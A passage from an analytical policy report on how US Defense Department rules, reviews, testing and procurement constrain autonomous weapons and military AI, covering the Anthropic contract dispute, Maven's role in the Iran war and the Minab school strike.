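In 2019, about seven years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. In 2023 the department declined to discuss particular systems. DefenseScoop's 2026 article *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive and about specific weapons in the review process. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had developed lethal autonomous weapons.

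If the spokesperson was right, the trigger rate up to 2019 was zero, so the review rule has no compliance rate for those years. An outsider would have to mark cases since 2019 as unknown.

The closest public look at practice comes from a broader inquiry by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including weapons and tools that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions, and published the results in October 2026. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) compares the answers with six tenets for responsible AI from a 2021 Pentagon memo. Most of the teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets,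 and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project after deployment.

The survey shows that people building military AI can be unsure about monitoring, which Directive 3000.09 requires before a reviewed weapon goes into use. It doesn't show a breach of the directive, because the tenets are guidance, some of the ten projects were still at an early stage, and it is not public which of them, if any, would need senior review.

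The GAO also found that the division that helps teach staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, and that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendation to deal with the understaffing but had not done so by late October.

### Why there may have been no reviews

The simplest explanation for the 2019 statement is that no weapon of the restricted kind had reached formal development. In 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described lethal autonomous weapons as not yet in widespread development, and the technology was much weaker in the 2010s. This explanation is more plausible because the first review comes late, so researchers could have experimented for years without reaching it.

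Exemptions may also have covered weapons that choose their own targets. This is likely for defensive weapons, since the directive exempts supervised systems that protect ships and bases from incoming fire. It is also possible for offensive weapons, if offices recorded that they intended to use them only with an operator picking the targets. To identify those offices, an observer would need to go beyond the specifications and compare the exemption records with what the weapons can do.

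The spokesperson's wording does not quite rule out waivers, since an official could say that a weapon with a waiver was never "required" to undergo review. But waivers are meant for urgent need, and it would be odd for the department to have used them while sending no weapon through the ordinary process. Waivers are the weakest explanation for the years before 2019, but they could become more important if the department fields autonomous weapons quickly.

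The remaining possibility is that the rule deterred people from proposing autonomous weapons, and teams kept an operator in the design to avoid the review. This is the only one of the four explanations in which the prospect of senior review clearly prevented a weapon. The constraint rate would not count such cases, because a weapon redesigned in this way never triggers the rule. The working group set up in 2023 might have evidence of them in its correspondence, if a service asked about a design, learned that it needed senior review and came back with a different one.

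Up to 2019, few systems were candidates for review and the exemptions were broad, which is enough to explain the empty list of reviews without assuming any hidden decisions. Deterrence may also have played a part, in which case the directive achieved much more than that list suggests. Too little is known about the years since 2019 to favour any of these explanations.

### What Congress now receives

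Congress has added reporting duties in three successive defence acts. Section 251 of the act for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary of defense to tell the defence committees within 30 days about any change to the directive and explain why it was made. Section 1066 of the 2025 act requires an annual report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, with lists of the systems approved, waived, under review and refused. Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires notice of each waiver within 30 days. The Institute for Law & AI counts this provision among the act's most notable AI measures.

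From the annual lists, a committee member could calculate how many weapons triggered the review and what share got a waiver. Even one refusal would be strong evidence that the review constrains the department, especially if an armed service had already spent money on the weapon. But the lists need not include weapons that offices classed as exempt or proposals that teams dropped before asking for approval. Congress could therefore learn that the department had issued no waivers and still not know whether the exemptions were too broad or the rule had deterred teams from seeking approval.

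It is unclear whether the committees have received any annual report. The Congressional Research Service described the duty to report in both its March and April 2026 papers but did not mention a delivered report. The law requires the secretary to inform the committees, so a report could exist without being public.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the use of AI in national security. It gave the secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and it requires a review of the directive every year after that.

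The memorandum does not specify what the update should change. The new directive has to fit a policy of "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but that policy also calls for rigorous testing and for AI systems that people can control. The update could fit this policy with either a lighter review or the current one.

A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth about the short deadline. He argued mainly on military grounds that hastily fielded weapons might kill American or allied troops, or civilians in countries that host US bases, and that those countries might then restrict access to the bases. An adversary would therefore have a reason to manipulate a weapon into causing such an incident. Gallego asked what safeguards the new version would contain and requested answers by 26 June.

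Horowitz was calmer, telling Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change" behind the memorandum's rhetoric. He said it made sense to update the directive as technology changed, and noted that the Pentagon had already announced an update. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the deadline was tight.

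The order to rewrite the directive is weak evidence that the senior review had been delaying weapons. Removing a step saves time only if that step caused delays, but the memorandum contains general complaints about bureaucracy and does not mention the senior review. The Arms Control Association reports an earlier 2026 order requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and reads it as implying that the department would reconsider its previous restraints more widely.

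No new version seems to have become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a text without publishing it. If it issued one, section 251 requires it to tell the defence committees. Until a text is published, outsiders cannot know what the rewrite changes or whether the department has complied with the president's order.

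When a new version comes out, the definitions and exemptions will deserve as much attention as the approval procedure. The department could widen an exemption and leave the officials with nothing to review, even if it kept both approvals. Outside experts have proposed changes to the definitions. Tan (2026) argues for updating them in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

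### The 2027 defence bill

Congress may write the existing review process into law, so that the department could no longer abolish it by issuing a new directive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes this provision of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting on 10 June. The bill also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

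The bill would also make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop them, have a fail-safe that enables manual control, and give their controllers adequate monitoring data. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each target selection. An inspector could check for most of these features but could hardly check whether a level of judgment is "appropriate".

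The supervision requirement may be stricter than the 2023 directive, which allows a weapon to operate unsupervised if senior officials approve it. It could also be hard to apply, because an operator cannot supervise a weapon that is out of contact. According to the Congressional Research Service, a main military reason for wanting autonomous weapons is that they can operate where communications are poor or absent. The rule's effect would depend largely on whether the department read it as requiring supervision at all times or only the equipment for it.

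Another provision would set up an incident repository to track system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Senior officials approve a weapon based on plans and tests, so a record of later problems would help show whether they had judged well. Near misses belong in the repository because a pattern may be visible only across many cases, as with the damaged boosters before the Challenger accident. Finding such patterns would require units to report incidents consistently and someone to compare the reports. The public would benefit only if the department released at least the totals.

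The bill would give the Pentagon's operational test office the job of ensuring these weapons work in realistic conditions, although the department has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. It would also ban using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting.

Most of this language comes from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that senior Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced in the U.S. Senate. The Republican majority accepted it into the committee's draft, along with substantial parts of a proposal on human judgment by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Writing the review into law therefore has support in both parties, at least on that committee.

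The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, MeriTalk reported. That version would require guidelines for AI systems that recommend targets or otherwise influence decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Both chambers must pass the same text before the president can sign it. In November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the act by its Senate bill number, S. 4784, which suggests that it had not yet become law. Congress could still change or remove the review, the supervision rule and the incident repository.

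## Procurement and testing in the United States

Outsiders know little about senior reviews, but they can see much of what the Pentagon buys. The department publishes budget requests and announces many of its contracts, and in 2026 two lawsuits made its negotiations with an AI company public. These records give a fair idea of how many autonomous systems the department wants and how soon. Evidence that the declared rules reached the people buying these systems is much harder to find.

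### From Replicator to the Autonomous Warfare Command

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, promised that a programme called Replicator would field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. It was meant to counter China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops with drones cheap enough to lose. Hicks said the department would keep to its responsible and ethical approach to AI and autonomy. The department planned to spend about $1 billion on the programme over two years.

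By the August 2025 deadline, the department had reportedly delivered hundreds of systems. Press accounts attributed the shortfall to unreliable systems, high prices and slow production. Those causes are unrelated to senior review, so the shortfall is not evidence that the directive caused delays.

The department moved the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group with a budget of $225 million. For fiscal year 2027, it asked Congress to give the group roughly $54 billion, about 240 times as much. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, put the whole department's dedicated portfolio for autonomy and AI in fiscal 2026 at $13.4 billion, about a quarter of the request for the group alone. Congress could approve far less, and manufacturers that struggled to deliver thousands of drones may not be able to use that much money quickly.

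On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. The command would have "service-like authorities" (powers like those of the army or navy), including over acquisition. Vincent reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) that Hegseth wants to "fuse procurement with operations at scale", with engineers and front-line units adapting drones together in short cycles.

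A planning team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes a memo of 30 November in which the team's leaders set 7 January 2027 for choosing a commander and 1 October 2027 for an initial capability. They also planned to discuss the necessary powers with Congress by the end of December. They wrote that if Congress does not legislate, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

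### Reviews in the buying record

The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a senior review for any Replicator system, and it may not have needed one. The first weapon it named, the Switchblade 600, is a small flying munition whose operator picks the target on a video feed, which would make it semi-autonomous under the directive. Other purchases were mainly reconnaissance drones, and the directive does not cover unarmed aircraft. Replicator could therefore have had a trigger rate of zero, even though the Pentagon advertised thousands of autonomous systems.

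The department could acquire autonomous weapon systems without buying new drones. In November 2024 it hired companies to write software for coordinating hundreds or thousands of uncrewed craft. If a later version let armed drones choose their own targets, the same hardware could become an autonomous weapon system. A researcher coding purchase records would miss the change, and would need the software release notes or the exemption files to detect it.

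The new command would make this harder to follow. The directive's two approvals work better for a weapon that engineers finish before handing it over than for a drone that a unit and a manufacturer keep changing near the front. None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns testing or review, but one would not expect such milestones in a one-page memo on setting up a headquarters. They would fit better in the implementation guidance that Project Agincourt planned to send to the armed forces by 4 December.

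Acquisition staff may also not come across the directive. Lugo and Davis used official policy libraries to compile a list of twenty documents that offices may use when they buy software under the Pentagon's rules. The list includes instructions on cost analysis, cybersecurity and intellectual property, but not Directive 3000.09. The researchers may have left it out themselves, and lawyers or senior managers presumably know about the directive. Still, an office that never asks whether its product is an autonomous weapon will not record why the product is exempt.

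### Who tests the weapons

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge weapons they wanted to buy. The services still run most of the tests, but the director's staff approve the test plans for major programmes, watch the tests and report the results to the secretary of defense and to Congress. By law, a major programme cannot go into full production until the director has reported on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon works in combat conditions.

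This rule has a much clearer trigger than the directive's senior review. But Congress wrote it for expensive programmes, and a service that buys cheap drones in batches may never reach the threshold unless the director adds the programme to the oversight list. The office's annual reports have the same bias, because they cover only systems under its oversight. For those systems, the reports are a good place to look for evidence of failed tests, since they are among the few public accounts of weapons by Pentagon staff who don't answer to the buyers.

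In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He argued that it did redundant work not required by law, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. The proposed two-thirds cut to its budget came later. The argument about duplication has some merit, since the services have their own test organisations. But those organisations belong to the services that want the weapons, and Congress set up the office to solve that conflict of interest.

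If Congress granted the full request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the group would have more than $1 billion for each person left in the test office. The comparison is rough because much of the money would buy many copies of a few designs, and testing a design once covers all its copies. The amount of testing needed depends more on the number of designs and how often they change than on the budget.

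To show with 95% confidence that a weapon picks a wrong target less than once in 1,000 engagements, testers need about 3,000 error-free trials. With 300, they could only rule out an error rate above about 1%. Simulation can supply many of the trials, but somebody has to check that it resembles a battlefield. If a manufacturer changes the software every month, the office would have to repeat this work twelve times a year for one drone.

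In June 2023 the GAO reported that the department was already buying a lot of AI without department-wide guidance for doing so. According to Lugo and Davis, the GAO also found that programmes applied the department's newer software practices inconsistently. These findings and the uncertainty about monitoring in the GAO's October 2026 survey suggest that declared rules do reach programmes, but unevenly. They don't show whether better guidance would have changed what any of the programmes built.

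### Two invented programmes and one rulebook

The Pentagon buys most of its custom software through the Software Acquisition Pathway, a set of rules for delivering software in small, frequent releases. Lugo and Davis examined whether those rules give an office enough guidance to buy AI. Real programmes are hard to study because they take years and their files are private, so they invented two programmes and traced each through the planning documents the rules require.

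One programme was an AI system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, running on equipment near the front, where communications are poor. The other, which served as a control, was ordinary software that plans fuel-efficient flights. If the rules were vague for both, the problem would lie in the pathway generally and not in how it handles AI.

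For each of five concerns, Lugo and Davis rated the guidance as explicit if it gave a direct instruction, such as a required document or a condition for a decision. They rated it partial if it was relevant but too general to follow in a repeatable way, and absent if there was nothing useful. The targeting system got one explicit rating, four partial ones and no absent ones:

| Concern | Rating | What the guidance leaves open |
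|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | How to record the origin, labelling quality and version of training data |
| Testing | Explicit | Little, if the office finds the supplementary AI guidance |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | How to link each release to the data, model and software behind it |
| Management after fielding | Partial | What fall in performance requires retraining or new approval |
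| Human oversight | Partial | Who checks, before development starts, that operators can override the system |

The rules were generally good enough for the flight planner on all five concerns. Its data come from known suppliers, its calculations give the same answer every time, and an operator can check a route against the fuel and the weather.

The Pentagon has written a lot about responsible AI, but much of it is in strategies and memos rather than the documents a programme has to produce. Human oversight is the clearest example. The department's ethical principles and its responsible AI strategy both cover it, yet the pathway's core instruction includes no fixed step to verify that the targeting system has a working override. An office that knows the subject can add the step itself, but one that doesn't may accept whatever the contractor proposes. This gap is what decoupling would produce,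 but it could equally come from slow implementation, since the core instruction dates from 2020 and most of the AI guidance is newer.

Lugo, who had worked in defence acquisition, assigned all the ratings because Davis is a software engineering researcher, so they report no agreement between coders. The distinction between explicit and partial is also hard to draw. Testing was rated explicit only because of supplementary guidance that the core rules do not fully incorporate, and human oversight was rated partial for nearly the same reason. The study also covers only planning documents, and a real office might have filled every gap itself or ignored explicit guidance. Lugo and Davis propose comparing the rules with actual contracts next, which would test more directly whether programmes apply the rules.

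### Which updates need a new test

The gap in managing fielded systems is probably the hardest to close. When programmers change a line of ordinary software, they can usually work out which functions the change affects and retest them. But retraining a model can alter all of its behaviour at once, including behaviour nobody meant to change. Lugo and Davis warn that an office may treat a retrained model as a routine software update and skip the checks it needs.

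Retesting everything after every update would be safest, and the department has come close to that with large language models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), cloud providers and the department test each new Claude model before it is used operationally. This is feasible because Anthropic replaces deployed models with new ones instead of patching them. Retesting would be far harder for a drone whose target-recognition software has to keep up with an enemy's new camouflage every week.

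The alternative is to retest only when a measurement crosses a limit, but the choice of measurement matters a lot. Suppose testers have 1,000 images, 950 taken by day and 50 at night. The old version of a drone's software correctly identifies 903 day images and 45 night images, or 94.8% overall. A retrained version gets 925 and 30 right, or 95.5%. Under a rule that requires a retest only when overall accuracy falls, the new version would not be retested, although its accuracy at night has dropped from 90% to 60%.

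Small losses can also accumulate. If the rule compares each version with the one before and tolerates a loss of one percentage point, five updates could add up to a five-point loss without triggering a retest. The same kind of drift led to the Challenger accident. A simple remedy is to compare each version with the last one that went through full testing.

A model can get worse without an update if the enemy changes its vehicles or the fighting moves from desert to city. Only monitoring in the field would reveal this. Lugo and Davis cite a government-wide memo from the White House budget office that supports such monitoring and recommends performance standards that a new version must meet before deployment. The memo sets no threshold for retraining, and Lugo and Davis propose that every AI programme define its own triggers for retraining, withdrawal and new approval before development begins.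 Programmes would then at least commit to those triggers before they knew which updates they wanted to ship.

### Anthropic's two limits

In the Anthropic dispute, a limit written by the company conflicted with a Pentagon rule. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were already looser than those for its ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These bans were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

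In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Hegseth turned what was already the department's practice into declared policy on 9 January 2026, when he ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

In emails to the Pentagon, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the ban on autonomous warfare on grounds of reliability. He argued that a ban on unlawful surveillance would not be enough, because AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

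The department's case was mainly about who should decide how the military uses Claude. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that the company's concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic had wanted an approval role in operations. He later said that at a December meeting its leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

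Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued the buyer's side for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration. Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that a vendor of critical software makes operations uncertain if it keeps control over lawful uses. This is a serious point, because a commander who relies on a tool in wartime needs to know that nobody will dispute the contract while the tool is in use.

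The department also denied wanting to do what Anthropic forbade. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell as saying that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If so, the limits would have changed little in the near term. The department may still have wanted them removed because its plans could change during the contract. "Human involvement" could also mean as little as a person launching the weapon.

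### The ultimatum and the courts

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he said, the department would label it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Congress created the supply chain risk designation to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

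The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here." In early March, the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Because the department relied on two different laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. Lin called the record "slim". The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic had no access to deployed models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. The ruling still left the Pentagon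 free to choose another supplier, which is the central point of *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way, two to one, on the designation under the second law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing authorised tasks, as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). At the May hearing, Katsas had said the model might be unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Concerns about unpredictability and opacity apply equally to the models the Pentagon went on buying from others. Anthropic's case differed because the department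 questioned whether it could trust the company, and the two courts disagreed about how much evidence the department needed to justify its distrust.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems.

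The government has not been consistent in practice. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model. In September, a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as not in full agreement about the company.

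### Whom the limits constrained

Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars as a result of its refusal. A company that kept the limits only for show would have had strong reason to give them up, so the refusal is good evidence that Anthropic meant them. It is weaker evidence that the published policy caused the refusal, because Amodei had argued against these uses in essays and interviews and might have refused them without a usage policy. In the same negotiation, Anthropic yielded on most of its other restrictions when a large customer objected.

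There is no public sign that Anthropic's limits changed what the Pentagon does with AI. While the department used Claude, nobody outside it could check whether it respected them. Once the limits became an obstacle, the department turned to other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal as the department and Anthropic split, and in a leaked memo Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater". Amodei was writing about a rival, and there is too little evidence from practice to show whether those safeguards constrain anything.

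When its contracts allow "any lawful use", the department is limited only by the law and its own policies. Directive 3000.09 is a policy, not a law, so a weapon could go into use without the required senior review and the use might still be lawful. A supplier that had accepted the standard wording would then have no contractual ground to object. The department can also change the directive without asking the suppliers that rely on it. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare would have still applied after such a change.

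## Fielding and use in the United States

The armed forces can leave more decisions to machines without breaking Directive 3000.09, because its strictest requirements depend on how it defines weapons and which ones it exempts. Some weapons that fire by themselves are exempt from senior review. Others could choose their own targets but count as semi-autonomous because their crews are instructed to choose them. Software that recommends targets for a person to approve may not count as a weapon.

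### Defences that fire by themselves

The Phalanx gun that protects warships from missiles, the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot missile batteries can engage targets under set conditions without a person authorising each shot. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out that these systems run on fixed if-then rules, so engineers can work out afterwards why one fired. They are exempt from senior review because they are supervised defences.

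During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft even though they had human operators. The operator of the battery that shot down a British Tornado jet had less than ten seconds to act. The Army responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that crews would have to take a deliberate step before firing. An officer later ordered launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare, but the order triggered an automatic engagement that destroyed another friendly aircraft. The officer either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. A coder who checked only whether a human acted before the shot would record that someone did, and would miss that the officer did not intend to fire.

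ARI cites research by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who argue that decades of automated air defence have made it normal for operators to approve the machine's recommendations. The process resembles the drift Vaughan found at NASA. Two accidents are too few to show how often supervision fails, but an operator can clearly meet the exemption's condition without being able to prevent a mistake.

### Semi-autonomous by instruction

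The US company Anduril makes Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets and hunt in swarms. It has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", who watches and can intervene, but crews have apparently kept more control. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, cited by Tan, the operator makes the final decision on each target. A drone that might qualify as autonomous is therefore semi-autonomous in the field, because of both its design and the procedures crews follow.

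An outsider would want to know how much the limits on firing depend on software and how much on manuals. If the software blocks firing without approval, removing that limit requires a new version, which leaves a dated record. If only a manual forbids it, a commander can lift the limit with an order, though the directive would require senior approval first.

The 2012 directive openly relied on crew procedures. It counted some homing missiles as semi-autonomous if crews followed procedures to "maximize the probability" that a missile would detect only the targets an operator had chosen. Gregory Allen quotes the directive's definitions in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022).

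Even an operator's choice of target can be ambiguous. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is unclear whether the drones are allowed to search the area for individual tanks. If they do, the software is arguably choosing the targets. The brigade could still record the attack as semi-autonomous, because an operator selected the formation.

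### Maven in the Iran war

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage with machine learning that analysts had no time to watch. The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies, now combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense, Steve Feinberg, made it a programme of record, which gives it a long-term place in the budget. Pentagon officials say commanders decide on every strike. If so, Maven is not an autonomous weapon under the directive and needs no senior review.

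The US military has confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, but the details come from the press. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. According to NOTUS, Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, and ARI cites reports that Claude ran inside Maven. If so, the military relied on Claude the day after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using it. Because people approved the strikes, this use would probably not have broken Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare.

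A thousand attacks in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but people may have had longer to decide on each one. If 20 teams had worked in parallel, each would have had about 29 minutes per attack, and planners may have prepared many targets weeks earlier. The word "supported" is also vague, since it could mean that Maven proposed the target or only that it displayed the map.

Maven's accuracy depends on where it is used. According to ARI, Maven's image recognition was first trained on data from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and it was of little use for monitoring refugee movements in Ukraine after Russia invaded. Developers had to add satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. An approver who had learned to trust the software in one theatre might not have noticed that it was less accurate in another.

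### The strike on the Minab school

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, and reportedly killed more than 120 children. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). It concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the target was military, and judged the strike to be the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

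According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission also rejected the idea that an attack on a neighbouring military site had hit the school by accident. Anzalone describes this as intentional targeting of a school building, but planners could have aimed at the building mistakenly believing it was military. US officials did not answer the mission's requests for information, so it had no internal information about how the school became a target.

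The United States has not formally accepted responsibility for the attack on the Iranian school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. Trump said in June that "mistakes are made", but also that he did not think the United States had done it. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) cites an unnamed US official who told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. In July, members of Congress called for the Pentagon to publish its investigation (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The Pentagon had still not done so in late October.

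Most public information about the cause of the Minab strike comes from Bloomberg, as relayed by other outlets. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* cites Bloomberg's reporting that US military databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, although it was operating as a school. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the site as a target. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but he was giving an opinion, not reporting a finding.

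If these reports are right, Maven passed on an error that was already in the database. An analyst working from the same database without AI could have made the same mistake. The speed of the campaign may have left less time to catch it, but no published investigation has shown that or blamed the AI.

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. It can now reassess old intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still cannot correct the official databases itself. Central Command also strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets. These changes suggest that the military saw weaknesses in how it checked targets.

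Other policies may have mattered more than Directive 3000.09. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the administration ended a programme that called for mapping civilian presence before attacks. Current and former officials also told Allam that the administration had lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. These changes could have greatly reduced the scrutiny each target got, even if a person still approved every strike.

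### "Always in the loop"

In 2026 a defence official told NOTUS that the military's policies include "ensuring a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official also attributed a similar assurance to Directive 3000.09, which has no such rule. The statement fits officials' descriptions of Maven better than it fits Phalanx, whose crew may only be watching. The department could reply that the critical decision was to switch the gun on, but if it can choose afterwards which decision was critical, the assurance can hardly ever be false.

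The official also said that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". But an operator can be accountable for a target they had no means to check. Witnesses at a September hearing warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

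Officers have misread the directive too. In 2021 a colonel working on defences against drones said that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle, and a four-star general made a similar claim about lethal force against people. CSIS's Gregory Allen called the colonel "simply wrong" and noted that the directive expressly exempts uses of autonomy that the colonel thought it forbade.

Such mistakes make it harder to measure how much the directive constrains practice. If officers kept an operator in their designs because they wrongly thought the directive required one, it constrained them beyond its actual rules. Allen wrote in 2022 that no part of the department had tried to take a weapon through senior review, and took this as proof of how demanding the review was. Some may never have applied because they believed approval was impossible. In that case, the Pentagon's efforts since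 2023 to explain the policy better could lead to more autonomous weapons without any change to the rules.

### Counting software as a weapon

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS want the directive to cover software explicitly. Their definition of an autonomous weapon system includes "any agent" that can select and engage targets once activated, whether it sits in a munition or is "the software that commands one and directs the force". They argue that the directive already defines autonomy by what a system does, but that people still read it as a policy about drones and missiles. They expect software to soon select and engage targets without an operator.

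It is unclear whether their proposal would cover Maven. Its definition would exclude Maven as long as a person approved each strike. But Bondar and Mande write that the directive would reach any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That wording could cover Maven, because its recommendations can lead to a kill, but it could also cover a program that sorts satellite images or schedules ammunition deliveries. Three senior officials could not review all such systems, so the broader version would need a workable limit.

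Frequent updates are another difficulty, because repeating the senior review for each one could make the review an insurmountable barrier. Allen proposed in 2022 that officials instead approve the process for producing training data and testing updates, and list in advance which new features would require another review. This would suit targeting software, but officials would be approving versions they had never seen.

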